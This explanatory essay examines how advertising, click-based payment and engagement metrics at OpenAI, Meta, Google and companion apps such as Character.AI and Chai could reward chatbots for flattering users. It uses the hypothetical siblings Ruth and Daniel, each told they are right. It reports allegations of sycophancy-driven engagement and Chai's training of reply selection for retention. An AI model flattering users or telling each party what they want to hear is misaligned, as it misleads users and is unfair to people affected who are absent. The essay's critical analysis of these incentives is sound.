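Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's total run rate was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November. As a rough estimate, advertising therefore still made up about 4 to 6% of the total. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the total, but Landymore (2026) describes it in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of how much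 customers will use the products over a year.

Ads will make up a smaller share of OpenAI's 2026 revenue than their $3 billion run rate implies. If the run rate rose steadily between the published figures and stays at $3 billion through December, ads will have brought in about $0.9 billion in 2026. That is less than 3% of the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI has projected for the year, according to EconoTimes.

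ChatGPT's advertising business is small, but it could still influence product decisions. OpenAI's total run rate hardly moved between the end of September and the end of November, and it finished about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Advertising roughly doubled between late August and the holidays. Managers who need growth will pay close attention to the part of the company that is growing, especially while they are trying to raise money and planning to go public in 2027.

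### Who sees ads, and how OpenAI picks them

Adults on the Free and Go plans see ads, while subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business plans don't. OpenAI also keeps ads out of accounts that it knows or predicts belong to people under 18.

Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages per day. These users earn OpenAI nothing unless they later subscribe, so the company limits what it spends on them. It has little reason to keep them talking, but it would still like them to come back and eventually pay.

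Go subscribers are unusual because they pay $8 a month and also see ads. In the earlier example, 300 messages cost the company $3, which would leave $5 a month from a Go subscriber before advertising. At 5% churn, that subscriber is worth $100. If ads bring in another $1 a month, the value rises to $120. Most of the company's incentive to keep this subscriber happy therefore comes from the subscription.

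An ad appears below ChatGPT's answer with a label and consists of a headline, a short description and one or more images. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI chooses it:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find ads on similar subjects.
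2. A language model trained for the purpose reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters remove ads that are irrelevant, break the rules, repeat another ad or belong to a campaign that has spent its budget.
4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check can still block an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late.

A separate model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, and the model that answers the user takes no part in the process. The two systems run on separate code, so ChatGPT can still answer if the ad system is down.

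Advertisers can also describe the kinds of conversation where they would like their ads to appear. A carmaker, for example, might suggest conversations about family cars. OpenAI offers advertisers no option to request a chatbot that takes the user's side.

### Payment by view, click or purchase

During the first months of the test, advertisers paid each time an ad appeared. In May, OpenAI added the option to pay per click. It explained that many people use ChatGPT when they are about to make a decision, and that a click can show that an ad was relevant. Advertisers can now also have the system look for people likely to buy something or sign up. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers still pay per click in some of these campaigns, so they pay for a visit even if the visitor buys nothing.

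Whether advertisers pay per view or per click changes which conversations are profitable for the company. Suppose an advertiser pays 2 cents per view or $4 per click, each answer costs the company 1 cent, and an ad appears under every answer unless the topic rules it out. Ruth spends 40 answers on her quarrel with Daniel, and each ad has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a click. Someone else spends five answers on which car to buy, and each ad has a 1 in 50 chance. The $4 is the middle of the range OpenAI suggests for a starting maximum bid, and the other numbers are invented.

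| Conversation | Profit if advertisers pay by view | Profit if advertisers pay by click |
|---|---|---|
| 40 answers about Daniel, with ads | 40 cents | −32 cents |
| 40 answers about Daniel, without ads | −40 cents | −40 cents |
| 5 answers about which car to buy | 5 cents | 35 cents |

Ruth's long conversation is the most profitable of the three when advertisers pay per view, but it loses money when they pay per click, because she isn't shopping and each answer costs more than it earns. By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns were bidding for clicks or outcomes, so the second column is closer to how ChatGPT now earns advertising money.

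Even when advertisers pay per view, another answer earns nothing if no advertiser buys the space beneath it, so a company with unsold space gains more from another advertiser than from another hour of conversation. In November, OpenAI signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, The Information reported in *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

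Payment by click gives OpenAI a reason to want people to come back often, even if each visit is short. Suppose a user has something to buy on one day in 20 and will ask ChatGPT about it only if they happen to be using it that day. Someone who opens ChatGPT on 10 days a month averages 0.5 shopping conversations a month, worth 17.5 cents at the table's rates. Someone who opens it on 25 days averages 1.25, worth about 44 cents.

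Social networks also sell ads by the click, and they still profit when people scroll for longer. In a feed, an ad for shoes can catch someone's interest between a friend's wedding photos. ChatGPT's ads depend more on the subject of the conversation, so another half hour about Daniel creates few chances to show a relevant ad. That difference would shrink if OpenAI chose ads based more on what it knows about the user and less on the current conversation.

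### Conversations without ads

Many moral conversations earn no advertising money. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bar ads from conversations that focus on contentious social, cultural or identity issues, and from political advocacy. They also bar ads from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or signs of personal vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness or "relationship distress".

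These rules could allow or exclude ads in Ruth's conversation, depending on what she writes. If she writes about missing her mother and no longer speaking to her brother, ads should not appear. If she calmly asks whether a person who cared for a parent has a better claim to the parent's car, an ad could well appear, since a passing reference to something sensitive doesn't necessarily exclude a conversation. Because the rules are based on distress and controversy, ads can still appear with everyday moral questions, such as whether to charge a friend for gas.

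*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a language model can reliably recognize sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. OpenAI relies mostly on automated checks and acknowledges that prohibited ads may sometimes get through, but its policies don't include an estimate of how often this happens.

If the rules work as written, they remove any direct reward for prolonging a painful quarrel. A user who spends hours telling ChatGPT about their loneliness costs OpenAI money and brings in no ad revenue during that time. OpenAI can recover the cost of its moral advice only if the advice makes the user more likely to subscribe or to return and ask about something that does carry ads.

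A short exchange can lead to extra shopping conversations at a lower cost than a long one. At the table's rates, a 40-answer conversation without ads costs 40 cents, so it would need to lead to more than one extra shopping conversation to cover its cost. A single answer telling Ruth that she is right costs one cent, which OpenAI would recover if one such answer in 35 led to an extra shopping conversation. Keeping ads out of sensitive conversations therefore discourages OpenAI from prolonging them, but gives it no reason to avoid brief flattery.

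OpenAI's ad rules may discourage agreement that makes Ruth angrier, because it is likely to push the conversation toward distress or swearing. OpenAI excludes ads from conversations that involve distress or in which swearing is central. A calmer conversation is more likely to stay open to ads, but the chatbot can still take Ruth's side in it.

### Advertising to people who think they have a case

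OpenAI has already narrowed the exclusions. In January it said ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics", but in April it stopped blocking them by default from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. In August it updated its policies to allow ads for licensed legal services in the US, including help with legal claims and preparing documents.

These changes could create a direct reward for agreeing with both sides of a quarrel. If Ruth asks who legally owns the car, a lawyer's ad could appear below the answer. She is more likely to click on it if ChatGPT has just told her she has a strong case than if it has suggested calling her brother. Daniel, who asks separately, would also be more likely to click if told he has a strong case.

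Suppose the chance of a click is 3% after an encouraging answer and 1% after a conciliatory one, and a click again costs the advertiser $4. Encouraging both siblings then brings in an extra 16 cents on average.

There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and it would break the company's promise that ads don't influence answers. OpenAI also still bars ads when someone is in urgent legal jeopardy or serious emotional difficulty, which would exclude many family disputes. But a company that ignored such promises could probably profit most directly from telling everyone they are right when giving legal advice, so ads there deserve closer scrutiny than car ads.

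### Hitzig's warning

Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models. She resigned in the week the ad test began and explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished. She objects that advertising gives OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules", though she doesn't consider ads immoral and accepts that they can pay for access for people who couldn't afford a subscription.

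People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. Hitzig fears that ads based on this information could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones wouldn't. She points out that Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then gradually abandoned those commitments under pressure from an advertising business that rewarded engagement.

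She believes something similar may already be happening at OpenAI. The company's principles don't allow it to pursue engagement solely to earn more from ads. But she writes, citing press reports, that it already optimizes for daily active users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". She thinks this can make people more dependent on the chatbot.

Advertising can make ChatGPT more agreeable in this way only if more use brings in more advertising money, OpenAI favors versions of the model that people use more, and people use an agreeable version more than a balanced one. The first condition is partly true, although it applies more to frequent visits than to long conversations. The reported target for daily users in late 2025 supports the second. The third has the least support, because people's stated preferences vary with what they are comparing and OpenAI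 has never published what made its flattering update popular.

The timing also complicates Hitzig's case, because her evidence that OpenAI pursued daily users predates its ads. Advertising probably didn't cause OpenAI to start pursuing them, but it can make doing so more profitable and therefore harder to give up.

OpenAI's current rules also weaken the link she draws between advertising and dependence. They bar ads from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence, so the most dependent users should bring in less ad revenue per message. A company concerned only with this year's ad revenue would prefer a user who visits every morning and occasionally buys something.

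Her broader worry about erosion has held up better. Within seven months of the launch, OpenAI had let advertisers pay by click, allowed ads alongside regulated advice and begun accepting ads from lawyers. None of these changes broke the five principles, and OpenAI had said from the start that it would expand as its safeguards improved. But they show how far an advertising business can change while its principles stay the same. In August, OpenAI said it would also explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could make it harder to keep ads separate from answers.

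Hitzig's point about candor suggests another way that agreement might earn OpenAI money. People may confide more in a chatbot that takes their side, and where personalization is on, what they tell it could help OpenAI choose later ads. This is speculation, and there is some evidence against it. In Hall and Hart's experiment, people wrote longer replies to the chatbot that challenged them.

### What OpenAI's pledges leave open

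A promise not to optimize for time spent is valuable because, taken at face value, it rules out releasing a version of ChatGPT on the grounds that it keeps people talking. Critics have complained for years that social media companies make product decisions this way.

The pledge covers how much time people spend on ChatGPT, but not how often they use it. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for half an hour four times a month spends two hours on it, and so does someone who talks to it for four minutes every day. OpenAI could therefore double the number of daily visits without increasing the total time. It openly tracks how often users return, and payment per click rewards frequent visits, so frequency matters more to its revenue than time does.

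The promise also concerns what OpenAI optimizes for, which outsiders can't see. A team might never set a target for time spent and still prefer a version of the model that happens to increase it. To judge whether OpenAI keeps its promise, outsiders would need to know which measures it uses when deciding to release a model.

OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers is more specific, and OpenAI has sensibly backed it by keeping the ad system separate from the model that answers. This makes it difficult for a carmaker to buy a favorable sentence. NYU Stern's center fairly objects that users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answers to favor a product, though outsiders could detect a large bias by asking the same questions many times.

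Even if ads run on separate software, advertising could still influence ChatGPT's answers through people's decisions. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT and one brings in 2% more advertising money because its users return more often. If managers count that in its favor, advertising has influenced the answers. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this. OpenAI says it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue, which suggests that it shouldn't, but it hasn't said whether the people who approve new models see advertising results.

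More importantly, OpenAI can keep the promise while ChatGPT still agrees with everybody. OpenAI says it optimizes answers for "what's most helpful to you". If it judges helpfulness partly by users' ratings, it may still favor answers that take each sibling's side, even without any influence from advertisers.

### Has ChatGPT become more agreeable?

No one seems to have publicly measured whether ChatGPT became more agreeable after it began showing ads, or whether it agrees more with users on plans with ads than with users on plans without them.

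OpenAI has reported that its measures of users' trust did not fall after it introduced ads, but that doesn't prove ChatGPT has stayed impartial. Flattery can increase trust, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so a more flattering ChatGPT might have raised those measures.

Researchers could test part of this without the company's help by opening Free accounts, turning ads off in a random half, and describing the same quarrel from each side with identical facts. If ChatGPT told both sides they were right more often in the accounts with ads, something about the version with ads would be the cause. Random assignment matters because people who choose to accept fewer messages to avoid ads probably differ from those who don't.

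Finding no difference between users with and without ads would prove little, because OpenAI may well use the same model for both. A change made to please users who see ads would then affect both groups equally. Comparing Free with Plus has the same problem, and the plans can also differ in other ways, such as which models they offer.

To detect a change that affected all users, researchers would need to compare answers ChatGPT gave before February 2026 with the current version's answers about the same disputes. But OpenAI has replaced its models since then, and a new model can be more or less agreeable for reasons unrelated to ads. Comparing countries where ads launched at different times might help, but only if OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's answers country by country, which seems unlikely.

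OpenAI probably has the best evidence of whether advertising has affected ChatGPT's sycophancy. It knows whether it has changed the weight it gives to users returning daily since February, whether its A/B tests measure advertising revenue, and how each new model scores on sycophancy. It now tests for sycophancy before every release, so it could publish the scores for successive models, starting before the first ad. The scores wouldn't isolate the effect of advertising, but a sudden rise after February would be a good reason to investigate further.

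### What might reduce the incentive

Hitzig rejects the choice between expensive AI for the few and manipulative AI for everyone else, and she proposes three alternatives.

One alternative to advertising is to have businesses pay for the public's access. A company that uses AI for work it once paid people to do, such as writing property listings, would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap plans. American telephone companies already contribute to a fund that keeps phone and broadband service affordable in rural areas and for poorer households. Business customers supply more than half of OpenAI's $50 billion in annualized revenue, so a surcharge of less than 12% would replace even the $3 billion from advertising.

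If only OpenAI charged this, some customers would leave for Anthropic or Google, so a law would probably have to apply it to every provider. The effect on flattery would also depend on how the fund paid out. A fixed sum would give a company no financial reason to attract extra visits, but a payment for each active user would again reward companies for bringing users back daily. A company whose chatbot people liked because it agreed with them would then collect more of the subsidy.

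Hitzig's second proposal keeps the ads but puts them under binding, independent oversight. A board of experts and users' representatives would decide which conversational data OpenAI could use for targeting, which policy changes were significant and what the company had to tell users. She compares this to German companies whose workers hold up to half the seats on the supervisory board, and to Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on content Meta has to follow. She notes that Meta's board has been criticized for how well it works. OpenAI revised its ad policies seven times between March and November 2026, and such a board would have decided which of those revisions were significant.

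The board as she describes it would govern data and advertising, but flattery comes from how a company trains and selects its models. To address it, the board would also need to see A/B test results and have some power over releases. It could then ask why the company had chosen a version that made more people return, and whether anyone had checked what that version told people about their quarrels.

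Her third idea is to place users' data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in the users' interests. She cites MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether to share their health records with researchers. A similar body could refuse to let Ruth's conversations about her family influence the ads she sees later. That would protect Ruth's privacy and make her less valuable to advertisers. But OpenAI could still show her ads that matched her current question, and would still gain from her coming back.

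The same kind of duty could apply to the chatbot company. Lawyers and doctors have a *fiduciary duty* to put a client's or patient's interests ahead of their own. A chatbot company with such a duty could not lawfully flatter Ruth just to bring her back. It might have to act like a good lawyer, who takes her side but also tells her when her case is weak.

A duty of loyalty to Ruth wouldn't require a chatbot to be fair to Daniel, even though it may be advising both of them. Law firms generally can't represent opposing sides in the same dispute without strict safeguards, but ChatGPT has no practical way to avoid doing so because it usually can't tell that two users' complaints concern the same car. The duty of loyalty would therefore have to include a duty of candor, so that each sibling heard about the weak points in their own case. Courts would find the duty of candor hard to enforce, because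 an answer can be too kind without containing anything false.

Limiting the number of ads would be simpler, but in economic models a limit can lead the company to give free users worse service. A limit would also do little to reduce flattery that already brings in subscription revenue.

OpenAI could make a more useful change on its own by extending its pledge not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT to cover whether users return each day, at least for personal advice. It would then judge a new model's answers about quarrels by whether they were fair to the absent person, and ignore whether the user came back the next day. OpenAI might lose some visits, but it would probably lose less by making the change now than later, because advertising is still a small part of its revenue.

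## Assistants owned by advertising companies: Meta AI and Gemini

OpenAI has to earn its advertising money inside ChatGPT, but Meta and Google already sell ads elsewhere, such as in Instagram's feed and beside search results. Their assistants can add to that income without showing ads in the chat. Meta can use what people tell Meta AI to choose the ads they see on Instagram, and a message from a chatbot can give them a reason to open the app. Gemini can keep people from taking their searches to ChatGPT.

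These indirect effects could be worth far more than ads in a chatbot. Google's search business brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that rate, losing 1.2% of search revenue would cost Google about $3 billion a year, as much as ChatGPT's ads bring in at their current pace. Google would therefore have good reason to offer Gemini even if the app never earned anything.

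### What Meta learns from a conversation

Meta announced on October 1, 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalize the posts and ads they see on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month by then, according to PPC Land's *Meta plans to use AI chat data for ad targeting starting December*. The policy took effect on December 16. Users can't opt out, although Meta automatically excludes the content of some conversations (Nusca, 2025, *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*).

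Someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking can expect to see more ads about hiking. A conversation about a family quarrel can be just as useful for choosing ads. Suppose Daniel, while complaining about Ruth, mentions that he now takes the bus to work. To use invented numbers, Meta shows him 1,000 ads a month at an average of 1 cent each, and can now replace 50 of them with car ads worth 5 cents each. That brings in an extra $2. If the conversation took 40 answers that cost Meta 1 cent each, Meta makes $1.60 from it. In the earlier example, the same 40 answers without ads cost OpenAI 40 cents.

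Nearly all of that value comes from Daniel's one sentence about a bus. Meta would have made $1.95 if he had mentioned the bus within five answers. This source of income therefore rewards a chatbot for getting people to reveal things, and long conversations increase that income only if people keep revealing more.

Meta says it doesn't use sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views to target ads, according to The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads*. Daniel's commute isn't one of those subjects. OpenAI's rules keep ads out of conversations that show relationship distress, but they govern where an ad may appear. Meta's ads appear later, in a feed, where nobody would connect a car ad with an argument about a dead parent's belongings.

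The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to oversee the practice and suspend it. EPIC's *Letter calling for FTC oversight* points out that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but didn't disclose until October 2025 that it would use conversations with them for advertising. People who know about the policy may tell the chatbot less, which would make their trust in it more valuable to Meta. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side.

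Meta has confirmed that it uses people's conversations with its assistant for ads. No public evidence shows that it has made the assistant more agreeable in order to learn more about people, and the idea that it has is conjecture based on what a company in its position would want.

### Bringing people back to the app

Meta AI is built into apps that show ads, so Meta can profit when a conversation merely gets someone to open one of those apps. A user might open Instagram to answer a chatbot and then scroll through their feed for ten minutes.

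In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines from Alignerr, a contractor that was helping Meta train chatbots to message people first. The chatbots, which users can design themselves, were to refer to earlier conversations. According to the guidelines, the aim was to improve "re-engagement and user retention". Meta said a chatbot would follow up only with people who had sent it at least five messages in the past 14 days, and would stop if they ignored its first follow-up.

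This is better evidence than exists for most companies, because it links a commercial goal to a chatbot behavior designed to serve it. But that behavior is sending messages, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Meta told the chatbots to agree with people. Ruth might be more likely to open a message asking about her brother if the chatbot had taken her side last week, but she might equally open it because she was bored.

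Meta also has a reason to keep conversations short. While Ruth is chatting, she is away from the feed, where the ads are, and the chat uses computing power. The ideal conversation for this purpose would end quickly and bring her back every day. Payment per click encourages the same pattern at OpenAI.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described a larger role for chatbots in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the average American had fewer than three friends and wanted something like 15. He thought AI probably wouldn't replace in-person relationships, but said many people have fewer of those than they would like. He also said people were already using Meta AI to prepare for difficult conversations with a partner or a boss.

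Helping Ruth prepare to call Daniel would be a very good use of a chatbot, and it could do so without agreeing with her. Zuckerberg's view, in the same interview, that people are usually right when they find something valuable and a critic thinks it is bad for them is more worrying. That rule is reasonable for entertainment, but applying it to moral advice would mean treating Ruth's satisfaction as proof that the advice was good, even though the advice also affects Daniel.

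### How Muse earns money

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that can carry out tasks such as shopping. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an assistant that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas", so it too can start a conversation.

Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Zuckerberg also wants to sell subscriptions and start earning from Muse sooner, as Sunny K S reports in *Meta's Muse AI*. He expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps, according to Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*.

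A fee on completed sales makes long conversations even less attractive to Meta than payment by click does, because a visitor who clicks but buys nothing earns it nothing. The fee also has little to do with who is right about a car. It would most likely reward agreement through trust, since people have to give a shopping agent access to their money and may be readier to do so if it has taken their side in other matters. But purchases are easy to check, and a user whose agent buys the wrong tires will probably not excuse the mistake because the agent was kind when she talked about her brother.

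### Google's search business

Some of the most direct evidence about an assistant's commercial purpose comes from undated internal notes, an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google. They record a discussion of how Gemini might affect Search and its ads. Nick Fox, a senior executive, saw three possibilities: Search would keep its traffic, lose it to Gemini or lose it to ChatGPT. He preferred the first and considered the last the worst, so he concluded that Google should support Gemini.

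Another executive, whom the notes call Vidhya, said repeated analyses had so far found no loss of search or ad traffic. But she thought a loss was inevitable and wanted to put ads in Gemini "ASAP". Others wanted a plan for when Gemini should send people back to Search, where Google could show them ads.

Google therefore had a reason to make Gemini popular before it carried any advertising. Searches about a quarrel like Ruth's never earned a search engine much, since few companies pay to advertise beside them. But if she gets used to asking ChatGPT about family troubles, she may also ask it, rather than Google, which tires to buy. Google could benefit from giving personal advice at a loss if Ruth then keeps bringing it her other questions.

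Gemini's share of the prompts that Americans sent to seven assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%, according to data from the measurement firm Comscore that Rijo (2026) cites in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Comscore didn't publish margins of error. The figures don't show whether agreeing with users contributed to Gemini's growth, and Google could have gained that share with better answers or by putting Gemini on people's phones.

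### Does Gemini carry ads?

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), whose question-and-answer section Google updated on October 26, says that Gemini chats "are not being used to show you ads" and that the company will clearly announce any change. The notice adds that other Google services may save and use activity under their own policies when people use them with Gemini, so the statement about chats doesn't rule out the use of that other activity for ads.

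Google's executives have become steadily more open to putting ads in Gemini. In December 2025 the trade magazine Adweek reported that Google had told advertisers it would do so. Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, called the report inaccurate and said there were "no current plans" for ads in Gemini, according to PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout*. Fox later said he was "not ruling out" ads there, as The Keyword reports in *Google Outlines AI Ads Strategy as Gemini Hits 750M Users*. In April 2026 Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, suggested that ad formats that worked in AI search could carry over to Gemini.

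The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a job listing for an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app. The listing calls for models that combine clues from several messages to tell when someone might want to buy something (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*). After the Bureau got in touch, Google changed "Ads" in the job title to "Monetization" but did not change the description. Google has not said when ads might appear or whether paying subscribers would see them.

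Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, attributes Google's plan for ads in Gemini to a loss of revenue from traditional search. That doesn't fit Google's results, which show search revenue rising 12% in the third quarter. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, gives the more plausible reason that AI searches earn less than traditional ones. Google could therefore worry about people switching to AI search even while its revenue is growing.

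Google already shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with ordinary search results, and in AI Mode, a conversational version of Search. Both are separate from the Gemini app. Google has also tested ads inside chatbots from two startups, iAsk and Liner, to protect its search ad business, according to PYMNTS's *Google Denies Report It Plans to Bring Ads to AI Chatbot Gemini*.

Google Search earns money mostly when someone clicks an ad. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that paid clicks on Google's own properties rose 8% in the third quarter and the average price of a click rose 4%. Together, these increases account for the whole 12% rise in search revenue. A longer conversation in AI Mode therefore adds revenue only if it leads to more clicks or more expensive ones.

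AI search has also changed the ads. In one Google format, a student looking at universities can chat with a university's own agent inside the ad. The agent works for the university, so its only reason to flatter the student is to encourage them to apply. According to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), since October 2026 Google can also use what it learns from people's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts to shape the ads they see in AI Mode. Access to this data reduces Google's need for users to confide in a chatbot.

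### Agreement or caution?

Nobody has shown that Meta AI or Gemini agrees with users because an advertising company owns it, and Cheng and colleagues' comparison of models provided no evidence of this. The argument therefore rests on the companies' incentives, which include reasons both for and against making a chatbot agree with its users.

Psychologists have found that people confide more in someone who seems to understand and care about them, and what users confide to Meta AI could help Meta choose ads. Agreeing with users might lead them to reveal more by making them feel affirmed, but a chatbot can also show a user that it understands her without telling her she is right.

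A company that wanted to learn about its users would probably do best with a chatbot that asks questions. Meta would learn more about Daniel by asking "How are you getting to work now?" than by agreeing with him. Such questions might also lead to better advice, since a chatbot that asks about both siblings' circumstances is less likely to accept one side's story as complete.

Advertisers and the public may punish a company whose assistant endorses ugly views, which is an argument for caution. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to flirt with children and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. US senators called for an investigation.

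Advertisers have limited power over Meta. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest its handling of hate speech, but the company's revenue for that quarter still rose 22% from a year earlier. Millions of smaller advertisers kept buying ads. Meta's assistant also poses less risk to advertisers than hateful posts in the feed do, because their ads don't appear under its answers.

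If Google puts ads in Gemini, brands will appear beside its answers for the first time, and advertisers will have a stronger reason to complain about bad answers. So an assistant that earns advertising money indirectly may be under less pressure to be careful than one that shows ads in the chat. This inference runs against the usual assumption that an assistant without ads is safer to ask for advice.

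Fear of bad publicity discourages agreement most where it is easy to expose. A journalist could ask Gemini about abortion as a supporter and then as an opponent, and publish the two answers together, so Google has good reason to keep them consistent. Ruth's and Daniel's conversations are private, and neither would embarrass anyone if it leaked. Caution therefore probably restrains agreement most on politics and prejudice, and least in everyday quarrels, where people are most likely to want a chatbot to agree with them.

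Researchers can still test some of this with Gemini, an opportunity they missed with ChatGPT. They could describe the same disputes to Gemini from both sides now, while it carries no ads, and repeat the test after Google introduces them. New models will complicate the comparison, as they would have with ChatGPT, but testing every release until ads arrive would at least show how much Gemini's answers vary without them.

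## Companion apps that sell a relationship

Meta's and Google's assistants mostly support the companies' other businesses, whereas a companion app has no other business to support. Its users stay only while they care about the character they talk to. If agreement makes people fonder of a companion, the company behind it should earn more.

Two of the best-known apps are Replika and Character.AI. Replika gives each user a single companion that can act as a friend or a partner. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said in 2024 that about 30 million people had signed up. Luka, the private company that runs Replika, doesn't publish its income. Character.AI hosts millions of characters, many of them created by users. Its finances are public in unusual detail because it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and its chief executive described them in a sworn declaration.

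### What people pay for

Most companion apps have several sources of income. Maoxiang, which belongs to TikTok's parent company ByteDance, sells a monthly plan for 25 yuan (about $3.70), paid story chapters, and a virtual currency called "cat food" at 100 units for 1 yuan. A Chinese article on the business site Huxiu, *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (roughly, "ByteDance's most profitable AI isn't Doubao?", 2026), compares these small, repeated purchases to those in games and online novels, and mentions one user who spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months.

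Character.AI offers unlimited free messages, while other apps charge for messages beyond a limit. It shows ads and sells plans from $4.99 a month with extras such as premium chat styles, according to the software directory page *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*.

People can become attached to any chatbot, as some did to GPT-4o, but OpenAI was mainly selling help with tasks. Companion app users pay for the attachment itself. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users described something like grief. Their companions could still talk about everything else, but these users no longer saw them as the same partners.

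When such a company is sold, the buyer also gets its users' attachment. In December 2026, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's app with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Adult users' chat histories and characters will move with the app so that they can continue without interruption, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A rival that built similar software couldn't copy a user's long history with a character.

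Companies that sell a relationship with a chatbot have little reason to plan for the relationship to end. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how people experience losing an AI companion, found that platforms treat these relationships as indefinite by default and give no deliberate thought to endings.

### Two hours a day, and still bankrupt

Heavy use did not make Character.AI profitable. It had about 12 million users a month, and its active users averaged about 120 minutes a day on it, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. In August 2026 it took in $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads, but it was losing $8 to $9 million a month.

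That is 44 cents of revenue per monthly user. Revenue and the loss together imply costs of $13 to $14 million a month. Computing made up 45% of costs, so if that share held in August, computing alone cost about $6 million, more than the company's entire revenue. Computing costs rise with every conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

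Lawsuits and regulators also hurt Character.ai. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Starting in October 2025, it restricted and then ended open-ended chats for users under 18. But the bankruptcy filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal costs, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

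Maoxiang earns about as much per user as Character.AI, though its users average only 14.8 minutes a day, about an eighth as long. It has taken in more than $22 million through Apple's app store since March 2024, with between one and two million active users in most months. That is very roughly 35 to 70 cents per user per month, not counting any income from Android phones or ads. In the first quarter of 2026, it earned more on Chinese iPhones than any other generative AI app, including ByteDance's own assistant Doubao, which has more than 200 million daily users.

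So a financially careful companion company would want people to care enough to pay, but would prefer that they not talk for two hours a day.

### Training on whether people keep talking

The most direct evidence that a company trained a chatbot for engagement comes from Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the training and its results.

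The researchers started with GPT-J, a small language model, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained a second model to score replies, using records of what users did after each reply in millions of real conversations, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was good. A reply counted as a success if the user kept talking and didn't press the button that asks for a different one.

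When someone sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the scoring model picked the one most likely to succeed. This changed what users saw without retraining the chatbot.

In a 30-day A/B test on new users, Irvine and colleagues compared three versions of the scoring model with no scoring model. They defined retention as the share of users who were active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

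| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would raise that to about 13%. In other tests, scoring lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

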